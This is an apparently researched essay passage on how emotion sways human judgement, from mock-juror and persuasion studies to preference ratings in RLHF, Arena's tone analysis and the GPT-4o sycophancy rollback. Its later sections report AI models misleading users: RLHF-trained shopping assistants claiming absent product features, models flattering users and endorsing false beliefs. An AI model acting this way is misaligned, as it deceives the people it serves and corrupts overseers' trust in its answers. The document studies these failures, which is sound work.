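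*The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors’ Emotional Responses* (Salerno and Phalen, 2020) examined the process more closely in a civil case. Its 211 American participants read about a crash in which a guardrail severed a motorist's leg. Both sides agreed about the injury but disputed whether the manufacturer had knowingly saved money on an unsafe part. Everyone read a medical description of the injury, and some also saw a photograph of the severed leg.

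Participants who saw the photograph reported more disgust, but not significantly more anger, fear, sadness or sympathy. The more disgusted people were, the more they agreed with claims on the motorist's side that had nothing to do with his leg, such as that the company knew the part was unsafe. They also agreed less with claims on the company's side that were just as unrelated to his leg. Both tendencies were associated with finding the company liable.

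The first step in this chain has the strongest evidence, because the participants who saw the photograph were chosen at random. The evidence for the later steps is correlational. Participants reported their verdicts, views of the evidence and feelings in a single questionnaire, so some may have adjusted their views of the evidence to suit a verdict they had already reached.

The photograph didn't increase the damages that participants awarded. Earlier civil experiments, which Salerno and Phalen summarise, had mixed results. Pictures of a child's bleeding leg raised damages, while pictures of an injured hand made people more willing to award some damages but no more likely to call the defendant negligent. It is hard to predict which answer on a form will change, so a team that measures only one could easily miss the effect.

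Disgust may also make people less responsive to good evidence. In 2017 Salerno gave 354 mock jurors a murder case with either a strong or a weak defence. Those who saw no gruesome photographs were less likely to convict when the defence was strong. According to CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone*, which summarises the research, gruesome colour photographs made jurors significantly less sensitive to the strength of the defence. An AI reviewer sickened by a transcript might likewise give too little weight to the log entry that clears the agent. A team that looked only at average severity scores could miss this, because most of the harm would fall on the few agents with a good defence.

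### Whose suffering counts

Phalen and colleagues asked whether mock jurors respond equally to all victims. They showed 1,261 White American adults a 27-minute video of a trial adapted from a real Australian case. The prosecution said that a man had killed his wife, and the defence said that she had killed herself. The researchers described the woman as White, Black or Latina. Participants saw photographs of her alive and smiling, photographs of her body with a knife wound in the neck, both sets or neither. The wound photographs were the same for every victim, except that the researchers darkened the skin when the woman was Black.

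These were the conviction rates:

| Victim | No photographs | Alive only | Body only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45% | 52% | 56% | 52% |
| Latina | 52% | 50% | 65% | 57% |
| Black | 51% | 50% | 52% | 46% |

Photographs of the body increased anger and disgust when the victim was White or Latina, and participants who felt more of these emotions convicted more often. When she was Black, the photographs did not clearly increase either emotion. Among participants who had also seen the victim alive, the photographs of her body increased sympathy and sadness too, but only if she was White.

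The experiment is stronger evidence about feelings than about verdicts. Phalen and colleagues expected the two sets of photographs together to have the greatest effect for a White victim, but the conviction rate was slightly lower with both sets than with photographs of the body alone. Their estimates of the effect through emotion for White and Black victims have overlapping margins of error, so the difference between the two is less certain than the effect for White victims. The researchers also acknowledge that the wound may simply have stood out less against darker skin.

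Even so, the pattern fits Bandes's point that people empathise most easily with those who resemble them. A person reviewing an AI system may feel more for a customer who writes in the reviewer's own dialect than for one who uses a translation tool. If so, the emotional shift would make reviewers less consistent and favour some groups of users over others.

The pictures of the woman alive had no significant effect on participants' emotions when they saw nothing else, and Phalen and colleagues cite an earlier test with the same result. Victim impact statements, in which relatives tell a court about their loss, seem to affect emotions more strongly. Phalen and colleagues cite some experiments in which the statements increased mock jurors' sympathy for the victim and others in which they increased anger.

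It is less clear whether victim impact statements lead to harsher sentences, and the effect may depend on which emotion they arouse. Van Doorn and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which people who watched the sentencing phase of a murder trial became angrier and sadder, but only the increase in anger made them more likely to choose the death penalty. Bandes and Salerno, in *Emotion, Proof and Prejudice* (2015), discuss victim impact statements and gruesome photographs, and argue that emotion can cause prejudice in subtler ways than courts have recognised, for example by changing how jurors deliberate.

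### How far the findings carry over

None of these people were reviewing AI systems, and nearly all knew their verdicts would affect nobody. Real consequences could make people more careful, as Wistrich and colleagues accept, but real litigants could also arouse stronger feelings than a paragraph about an invented one. Evidence from actual courts is limited. In a 1966 study of American criminal trials, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel attributed about a fifth of the disagreements between judges and juries to the jury's sympathies. A more recent analysis of real rulings on police searches found that judges take the seriousness of the crime into account, much as judges did in the drug-test experiment.

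The artificial setting of these experiments may matter less for AI review than for law. A rater who reads a short exchange between strangers, gives a verdict and never learns the outcome is doing something quite like answering Wistrich's questionnaire. Mock jurors who decide alone are also a fair model for raters who work alone, but a worse one for a release committee. Discussion might correct or entrench an emotional reaction, and the experiments on photographs mostly left discussion out.

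The litigants contrasted sharply, so the shift in an ordinary review queue would probably be smaller. Few pairs of customers differ as much as a dying accountant and a violent teenager. On the other hand, Wistrich and colleagues described their litigants in restrained prose, without pictures. The agent in the widow's case wrote four paragraphs, and a language model can write as movingly as its user or developer likes.

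The experiments also gave people few options. In the marijuana case, a real judge could have convicted the accountant and suspended the sentence, but the questionnaire allowed only a yes or a no. If it had also offered a choice of sentence, some of the sympathy might have affected the sentence instead of the verdict. However, the federal judges in the visa case could choose a sentence, and their rulings still seem to have shifted.

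Wistrich and colleagues chose close or loosely defined questions. They expect that few judges would defy a clear rule out of sympathy, and they point out that most cases in real courts are clear. A team whose reviewers see every transcript would therefore probably see a smaller average shift than the judges showed. But many teams could save time by letting software settle the obvious cases and sending only the doubtful ones to people. Their reviewers would then see almost entirely close calls, where the judges' results suggest that sympathy has the most influence.

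## How stories and single victims change judgment

A few sentences about a litigant were enough to change judges' rulings. Reviewers of AI systems often read much longer accounts that are more like stories, in which a customer has a problem, an agent tries to solve it, and something goes wrong. Research on persuasion gives some idea of how much the story form itself matters, though most participants were students or members of the public, and few had to reach a verdict.

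### How absorption works

Green and Brock (2000) proposed the theory of narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They borrowed the idea from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who leaves home, loses touch with some of what is true there, and comes back slightly changed.

In Green and Brock's version, an absorbed reader finds it harder to recall facts from outside the story, including those that contradict it. The reader's beliefs may then change for several reasons. Absorbed readers think of fewer objections. The events also feel more like personal experience, which people trust. And readers who grow attached to a character may give more weight to what that character believes or goes through.

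A reader absorbed in a story may concentrate as hard as someone thinking critically about an argument, but only on the story, without comparing it with what they already know. A reviewer could therefore read every line of a transcript closely and still not check it against the policy.

Researchers usually measure absorption with a questionnaire. Green and Brock's has 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", which readers rate from 1 to 7 after they finish. Some statements concern whether the reader's mind wandered, and four concern how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or things. A single score doesn't show how absorption changed during reading. Green and Appel describe research that found viewers of film excerpts were most focused at the suspenseful moments. If transcripts have a similar effect, reviewers may be least likely to think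 of outside facts just before the agent makes its mistake.

In Green and Brock's first three experiments, students read a true account of a little girl whom a psychiatric patient stabbed to death in a shopping mall. Across the three, students who were more absorbed in the story thought such violence was more common and favoured tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, although the story argued for neither view. In one experiment, 69 students also went through the text again and circled anything that rang false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half between 10 and 11.

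Labelling a story as fact or fiction made little difference. Many students forgot the label in the early experiments, but students in the fourth had to confirm it before reading, and it still had no effect. Knowing that the distressed customer in a test transcript is simulated may therefore do little to stop a reviewer from being swayed.

The fourth experiment was also designed to change how absorbed people were, using a gentler story about a boy and his dog stranded on the ice without food. Some students read it normally, while others looked for words too hard for a nine-year-old. Those looking for hard words were less absorbed and agreed slightly less with ideas the story implied about loyalty and friendship, averaging 4.65 on a 7-point scale compared with 4.86 for those who read normally (a d of about 0.34). People who hadn't read the story averaged 4.50.

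This experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the other three, but it isn't conclusive. The word-hunters remembered slightly less of the story, and when Green and Brock adjusted for memory test scores, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant. In an earlier attempt with the murder story, word-hunting had not reliably reduced absorption, and some students said they had tried to look for hard words but got caught up in the story. A reviewer with a checklist might also get caught up in a gripping transcript.

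### What the pooled results compare

Meta-analyses have linked being absorbed in a story to holding attitudes and beliefs that match it. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021) cites an average correlation of .32 between the two. It also cites a similar average, .33, from *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 76 articles.

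Both numbers come from comparing more absorbed people with less absorbed people, so they don't measure the effect of using a story instead of another kind of message. Suppose reviewers read the widow's story from the electricity supplier's log. Those who already think the approval rule is heartless may become absorbed more easily, and they may also judge the agent more leniently. Absorption and leniency would then go together even if the story had changed nobody's mind.

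Green and Brock tested whether prior agreement explained their results. In an extra study of 50 students, beliefs recorded at least five weeks earlier didn't predict who became absorbed. But other differences between readers could still produce a correlation between absorption and beliefs. And even if absorption changes beliefs, the correlation doesn't measure how much more absorbing a story is than a plain report.

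Other meta-analyses compare messages directly. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) looked at the effect of exposure to a story, which Xu and colleagues describe as a comparison with no message. *Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun) compared how much people resisted stories and non-story messages. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) compared how persuasive the two kinds of message were, both immediately and later.

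| What the figure compares | Outcome | Average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More and less absorbed people | Agreement with the story | r = .32 | Cited by Xu and colleagues |
| A story and no message | Beliefs | r = .17 | Braddock and Dillard |
| A story and no message | Attitudes | r = .19 | Braddock and Dillard |
| A story and a non-story message | Counterarguing | r = −.13 | Ratcliff and Sun |
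| A story and a non-story message | Persuasion, immediately | d = 0.14 (r of about .07) | Oschatz and Marker |
| A story and a non-story message | Persuasion, 1 to 180 days later | d = 0.16 (r of about .08) | Oschatz and Marker |

The last three rows are the most relevant to AI review, because a reviewer always reads something, either a story or a plainer account. Stories do have an advantage on average in that comparison, but it is small and varies widely. Xu and colleagues cite a reanalysis of studies on health messages, which estimated that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from r = −.11, where the story does worse, to r = .24.

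Oschatz and Marker combined 14 studies that tested people immediately after one message and again about two months later, on average. The difference in effect between stories and other messages was about the same both times, though the effects of both may have faded at the same rate. An incident that a committee member read as a story in March could therefore still have somewhat more influence on a release decision in May than if they had read about it in another form. All but two of the studies were about health, so the timing might differ for other subjects.

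Two of their results complicate the theory. Stories had a clear advantage in changing attitudes and intentions, but no reliable advantage in changing beliefs. Absorption also accounted for only about 0.01 of the 0.14 immediate advantage, although the analysis had too little statistical power to be conclusive. Stories may persuade people partly for reasons other than absorption.

### One story, three audiences

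Xu and colleagues gave three groups of Americans the same two messages arguing for public spending on childcare. One told the story of Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggled to find affordable childcare, and the other made the case without characters or a plot.

Among 1,747 members of the general public, the story was slightly less absorbing than the plain message and provoked slightly more counterarguing, contrary to the theory. It still persuaded people who had opposed the policies, so something other than absorption or reduced resistance must have changed their minds. Among 297 state legislators, the two messages were equally absorbing, but the story provoked more counterarguing (d = 0.32) and made legislators less willing to promote the policies. Most of that backlash seems to have come from Republicans who already opposed the policies. Only the third group, 500 people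 from a website for paid research volunteers, found the story more absorbing, and they argued with both messages about equally.

The groups differed in more than their jobs. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 20 seconds on a message, which removed about 30% of the first two groups but only 5% of the volunteers. The volunteers took part in May 2020, when the pandemic had closed many childcare centres. Xu and colleagues can't rule out timing as an explanation, though they doubt it accounts for everything.

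The legislators are the most interesting group for AI review because they had authority over the subject, knew the arguments and had reason to suspect that someone was trying to influence them. Experienced reviewers may resist a moving transcript for similar reasons, or even mark the agent down for it. But legislators have party loyalties and voters to answer to, and most reviewers don't. Effects found in paid online volunteers may differ in size, or even in direction, among a team's own staff.

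### When one case outweighs the data

Reviewers often have to weigh a striking case against figures that point the other way. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) combined 61 papers comparing how persuasive anecdotes and statistics are. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the threat was severe, the subject was health or the decision affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the subject was not health or the decision affected other people.

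Most AI reviewers decide on behalf of others, which should make statistics sway them more than anecdotes. But many of the incidents they review involve severe harm or medical advice, which should have the opposite effect. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger in a review.

*Involved but Inaccurate*, an earlier working paper by some of the same researchers (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014), suggests that whether people rely on better evidence when more is at stake depends on why the decision matters to them. In one experiment, 293 people chose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. One had better customer satisfaction ratings, while a colleague's personal experience favoured the other. People relied less on the colleague when the choice simply mattered more, but relied on the colleague more when it mattered more because they felt vulnerable. A reviewer whose own teenager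 uses a chatbot may therefore take great care over a report of harm to a teenager and still give that one case too much weight.

*The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) examined 30 systematic reviews and found that stories were generally more persuasive than the alternatives, but that the results were mixed when the alternative was statistics.

Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measured. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014), a meta-analysis of health messages, statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found a similar pattern for environmental messages. Stories increased people's intention to act and their sense of risk, especially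 when the story was a video. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on the circumstances, and was stronger, for example, when the statistics were about the audience's own area.

These results agree most about intentions. They conflict on attitudes because Oschatz and Marker found an advantage for stories, though they compared stories with all sorts of plain messages, not just statistics. If the pattern for intentions holds in AI review, a moving incident may change whether a committee wants to delay the release more than it changes what the committee believes about the model's failure rate.

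Giving weight to a single case is sometimes right. If the criterion is whether a model will ever reveal a customer's address to a stranger, one genuine transcript of it doing so is enough to decide, even if the failure rate is low. The same transcript is almost useless for judging how often the model does so.

### One named victim

The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to help one identified person more than an anonymous person or people described only by statistics. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published the best-known demonstration in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007). Students who had just earned five dollars for filling in a survey could give some of it to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and read about her hunger and poverty. Others read figures about food shortages affecting millions of people in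 Africa.

In one experiment, students gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia and $1.14 after reading the statistics. A third group, who read both, gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the story's appeal. In another experiment, the researchers first told some students that people tend to give more in response to a single victim than to statistics. Those students gave less after reading about Rokia, but no more after reading the statistics.

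Rokia's appeal differed from the other in many ways besides the number of victims, including the photograph and the details of her life. Each student also saw only one appeal, and people who compare cases side by side may decide differently.

Later research suggests the effect is much smaller. When Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the available experiments in 2016, they found an average correlation of only .05 (a d of about 0.1). The effect appeared mainly when people saw a photograph of a single child who was living in poverty and wasn't to blame for it.

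In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed that meta-analysis and found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones. They also repeated the Rokia experiments with about a thousand people and found practically no difference between the appeals. Participants only said what they would give, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on real donations. But it is strong enough that a review team shouldn't expect a large shift in judgment just from naming a user in an incident report.

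Maier and colleagues suggest that people may be insensitive to the number of victims rather than especially generous to a single victim. If so, a reviewer rating severity might give much the same score to a fault that overcharged a dozen customers as to one that overcharged twelve thousand, whether or not the report named anyone.

### When suffering counts against the victim

People sometimes judge a victim harshly instead of sympathising. In a 1966 experiment by Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons, students watched another student apparently receive painful electric shocks for mistakes in a learning task. Those who believed that her suffering would continue described her less favourably than those who could vote to end it. Lerner argued that people want to believe the world is fair, and that when they can't help an innocent victim, they can protect that belief by thinking less of the victim.

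Later experiments didn't always find this effect. A 2020 meta-analysis by Rael Dawtry and colleagues, *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, found that people disparaged innocent victims more in studies with greater emotional impact, such as those where the suffering was vivid and seemed real. The studies with the most impact were also the oldest, so something else about early research might have explained the pattern. The researchers therefore ran two new experiments, and again found that greater emotional impact led people to think worse of the victim.

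An AI reviewer is in a similar position to Lerner's students, because the harm in a transcript has usually happened already and the reviewer can't undo it. If a chatbot gave a man dangerous advice about his heart medicine, a distressed reviewer might start to think that only a fool would have asked a chatbot, and blaming the man could make the chatbot's fault seem less serious. A vivid account would then produce a more lenient verdict than a flat one, the opposite of what most people would expect. If some reviewers react with sympathy and others with blame, these reactions could cancel out in the team's average score.

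### One incident, reported two ways

Suppose the electricity supplier's agent also arranges repayment plans for customers in debt. It must never set a monthly payment higher than the customer says they can afford. After a complaint, the supplier asks a reviewer how serious the problem is and what to fix.

One version of the report, invented like the rest of the case, is about Marek, a hospital porter. He told the agent he could afford £40 a month, but it set up a plan for £140. He questioned the figure twice, and both times the agent assured him it was right. The first payment emptied his account the day before his rent was due. He borrowed from his sister and lived on toast for a week.

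The other version is a table of 200 plans that the supplier picked at random, one of which happened to be Marek's:

| How the customer wrote | Plans checked | Plans above the limit | Median monthly excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 160 | 4 (2.5%) | £15 |
| Through a translation tool | 40 | 8 (20%) | £12 |

A reviewer who reads only about Marek can't tell how often the fault occurs, and may not think to ask. His case is also a poor guide to the others. He wrote in English, while customers who used a translation tool were eight times as likely to get a plan they couldn't afford. His £100 excess was far above the median. The reviewer might recommend a cap on large payments, which would have helped Marek but few of the other eleven. Or they might lower the severity score because they wonder why Marek didn't cancel the payment.

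A reviewer who sees only the table would probably find the translation problem in seconds. But the table includes Marek only as one of the four cases in the first row, and it gives a median instead of the amount he overpaid. It has no column for whether the customer objected, so the reviewer wouldn't learn that the agent twice defended a wrong figure when someone questioned it. That may be a more serious fault than the original mistake, and it might have happened to others. The reviewer would also have little reason to consider that an extra £12 a month could leave someone unable to pay their rent.

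If the two reviewers reach different verdicts, it is because they have read different facts, not because of an emotional shift. In matched versions, both reviewers would get the table and the same facts about Marek, including his queries and the emptied account, but only one would read about the toast.

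## Preference ratings: how emotional tone enters training

A bias that many preference raters share can affect every answer the finished model gives, whereas a moving transcript can change the verdict on a single incident. The size of the bias's effect depends on how developers turn raters' choices into scores and how training uses those scores.

### From choices to scores

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score and assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

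P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The chance never reaches 100%, which allows for raters who disagree or make mistakes. The lead equals the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses, so an answer that wins 75 of 100 comparisons leads by ln(75/25), or about 1.1.

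In RLHF, the reward model scores each answer using the text of the prompt and the answer. Developers adjust the model so that its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Those choices don't include the raters' reasons, so any points the model learns to give for condolences count the same as points for accuracy.

### Tone in Arena's votes

One large public record of such choices comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer by whatever standard they like. Arena ranks the AI models using the Bradley-Terry model, with one score for each AI model instead of one for each answer.

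In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, posted *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, in which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to separate the content of answers from their style. They added differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how each affected the vote. Length had the largest effect. The adjusted scores estimated how strong the models would be at equal style. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

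In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone. They had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones, ignoring the user's messages and how cheerful the subject was. A "very positive" chatbot was extremely enthusiastic and encouraging, while a "neutral" one was calm and factual.

Adjusting for style, tone and emojis together moved Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental down the rankings and Claude 3.7 up. Meta had designed that version of Llama to win votes. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The combined adjustment doesn't show how much of Llama's fall was due to tone, but positive tone still had a strong effect in an analysis that left out formatting.

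In head-to-head comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun.

Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational. It didn't rewrite the same answer in two tones and assign the versions at random. Newer models seem more emotionally expressive and are usually more capable, so enthusiastic answers may win partly because better models write them. The 64% win rate isn't adjusted for which models were competing.

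### When a warm mistake beats a correct answer

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the whole 64% is due to tone, a very positive answer would score ln(0.64/0.36), or 0.575, higher than an equally good neutral one.

Suppose also that raters can't easily check the facts, and that they choose a correct answer over a flawed one only 60% of the time when the tone is the same. This invented figure gives the correct answer a lead of ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.405. If the effects of tone and correctness add together, a flawed but very warm answer leads a correct neutral one by 0.575 − 0.405 = 0.170, so raters choose the flawed answer about 54% of the time.

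The result depends heavily on both assumptions. This table shows how often the flawed, very warm answer would win:

| How much of the 0.575 lead is due to tone | If raters pick the correct answer 60% of the time at equal tone | If they pick it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 54% | 31% |
| Half of it | 47% | 25% |
| None of it | 40% | 20% |

If raters spot the error only 60% of the time, the flawed answer wins more often than it loses only once tone accounts for about 70% of the lead. Raters who spot it 80% of the time still prefer the correct answer even if tone accounts for the whole lead. Warmth should therefore distort ratings most on questions that raters can't check, such as the tax question in the first section. But even where the correct answer wins, tone narrows its margin and so weakens the training signal for accuracy.

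### Warmth or agreement?

Enthusiastic answers often praise or agree with the user, and people may like the agreement rather than the enthusiasm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, separated the two in an experiment with 804 Americans. Participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute adapted from a Reddit post whose writer had been judged in the wrong by readers there. They then read one AI reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the writer's behaviour, in a style that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like.

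Participants rated the endorsing replies 0.64 points higher for quality on a 7-point scale. The warm style did not significantly affect the rating.

Two further experiments found that people preferred agreement. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 0.46 points higher than those who talked to a more critical one. Afterwards, they were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies roughly 9% to 15% higher.

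This is a good reason to doubt that tone alone accounts for the 64% in Arena's votes, but it doesn't rule out an effect of tone. Each participant saw only one reply, while preference raters see two side by side, which makes a difference in warmth easier to notice. The experiments also didn't include a reply that took no position, so some of the gap may come from people disliking criticism rather than enjoying agreement.

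Participants were also judging replies about their own behaviour, or behaviour they had imagined as their own, whereas a hired rater often judges an answer to a stranger. Still, data collected for training show a similar preference. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues coded pairs of answers for 24 features and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. The separate estimates for explicit and implicit agreement are less reliable, because the data couldn't fully distinguish the two.

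Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that this preference is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because raters may hold the mistaken belief expressed in their prompt and mark down the answer that corrects it. A developer could test this quite cheaply by having a second group rate the same answers.

### Why buying more ratings doesn't help

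Individual raters' feelings cancel out in a large dataset only if raters are as likely to dislike comforting answers as to prefer them. If raters lean the same way, their shared preference remains in the data.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) models how preference labels change when some raters are under strain from their work. In their model, the average preference shifts by the fraction of labels that come from strained raters, multiplied by how far strain changes those raters' choices. Suppose unstrained raters would choose a comforting answer and a plain one equally often. If 30% of the labels come from strained raters who pick the comforting answer 70% of the time, raters choose it in 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56% of all comparisons.

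With 100 independent labels, the measured rate would usually fall within about 10 percentage points of 56%, and with 10,000 it would usually fall within one point. The extra labels make the measurement more precise but don't correct the error in the 56% figure.

Raters who work for the same contractor, on the same shifts and with the same material, may also make similar errors. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the size of the bias, but makes it harder to measure. Ordinary quality checks may also miss the bias, because raters who share it will agree with one another, and a reward model that has learned it will correctly predict the choices of similar raters.

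The paper offers a hypothesis and an audit plan, not evidence that this has happened. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who review harmful material, and the percentages in the example above are illustrative. The researchers predict that strained raters will favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and put off practical advice.

Their audit would give a model 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: trauma and grief, loneliness, plain requests for information, and borderline safety cases. Its measures would include how early validation appears in each answer and how much validation there is relative to suggested next steps. A general preference for friendliness should make answers warmer in all four groups, while the proposed effect of strain should appear mainly in answers to distressed users.

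Even a clear result wouldn't show that strained raters were responsible, since a developer might have chosen that style on purpose. A more direct test is whether individual raters choose validating answers more often as their exposure to distressing material builds up, but only developers and their contractors have the records to check.

### How training enlarges a small bias

A reward model that has learned a 56% preference for the comforting answer scores it only 0.24 higher than the alternative, but training can turn this lead into a much larger difference in behaviour. Developers usually train the main model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The ideal mathematical solution multiplies the model's starting odds of giving one answer over another by e^(lead ÷ penalty strength).

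Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the comforting answer and the plain one, and that the two answers would earn the same reward if the raters were unbiased. If the penalty strength is 1, the trained model writes the comforting answer 56% of the time, matching the raters' preference. This rises to 62% if the penalty strength is 0.5, and to 92% if it is 0.1. These penalties are only examples, and real training doesn't reach the ideal solution exactly, but a model can end up with a much stronger preference than the people who rated its answers.

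Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a trait more common if answers with that trait are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers. When training is gentle, this happens if answers with the trait earn more reward on average than answers without it. The effect is small if the starting model almost always or almost never shows the trait, because its answers then vary little in that respect.

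Sycophantic answers can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than honest ones. This happens if raters slightly prefer the sycophantic answer in most pairs but overwhelmingly reject it in a few, and those heavy losses outweigh the narrow wins.

The researchers also tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The answers that agreed received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

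They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, but reduced it on the rest, which were the majority.

This experiment measured agreement with false beliefs, not emotional tone, but the proof applies to any trait. As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but haven't tested it in a full training run. The penalty also requires software that reliably detects agreement, which is difficult when an answer agrees only through what it emphasises or leaves out.

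### What happens to the models

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined small Llama models before and after RLHF that aimed at immediate user satisfaction. In one set of tests, the models acted as shopping assistants for customers who could see only each product's price and had to rely on the assistant for everything else.

After training, over 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a reported 48% increase. The assistants also became far more misleading. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed it was there 12% of the time before training and 68% afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 21% to 85%. The model still seems to have judged what was true almost as well as before, but it became less likely to report it.

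Paltering (using true statements to mislead) also became more common, as did vague wording, empty rhetoric and claims without evidence. These increases were much smaller on a broader set of tasks. Another language model labelled the responses, and the people who checked its work often disagreed with one another about what counted as misleading. The study shows how satisfaction ratings can reward a pleasant falsehood when the customer can't check it, though it wasn't about warmth.

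Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of warmth itself. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and asked the models questions with known answers, including some medical questions.

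On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models, and the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. They were also more likely to go along with a user's mistaken belief. As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models stayed about as accurate as before or became more accurate, so retraining alone doesn't explain the errors.

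Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a release committee that saw only those scores would have seen no sign of a problem.

These models learned by copying examples, not from preference ratings. The experiment therefore shows what can go wrong when training pushes a model towards warmth, but it doesn't measure how strongly real raters push models that way. Ibrahim and colleagues mention raters who reward warmth over correctness as one possible reason for the link between warmth and error.

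### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. Three days later it began a full rollback because the updated model was sycophantic. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

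OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test that separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from the other changes.

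OpenAI's review before the release also failed to catch the problem. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later said this was the wrong decision.

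The user data, like the testers' unease, were largely a record of feelings, namely whether people had enjoyed the conversation, though someone deciding on the release might have seen them as hard data. The testers' unease was more useful because they knew how the model was supposed to behave. This fits Maroney's view that an emotion can contain a judgement worth checking. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

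### When warmth is part of the answer

Some of the points a reward model gives for warmth are deserved. If someone asks how to tell their children about a cancer diagnosis, a tactless answer is worse, even if all its facts are correct. And if raters are asked only which answer they would rather receive, a rater who prefers the warmer one is right to choose it.

Adjusting for tone can therefore remove credit for real quality in a model's answers, even the quality of their content. Li and colleagues point out that explaining the reasoning step by step may make an answer both longer and better, so adjusting for length penalises some of the improvement. Similarly, a model that responds closely to users' needs may be both warmer and more helpful.

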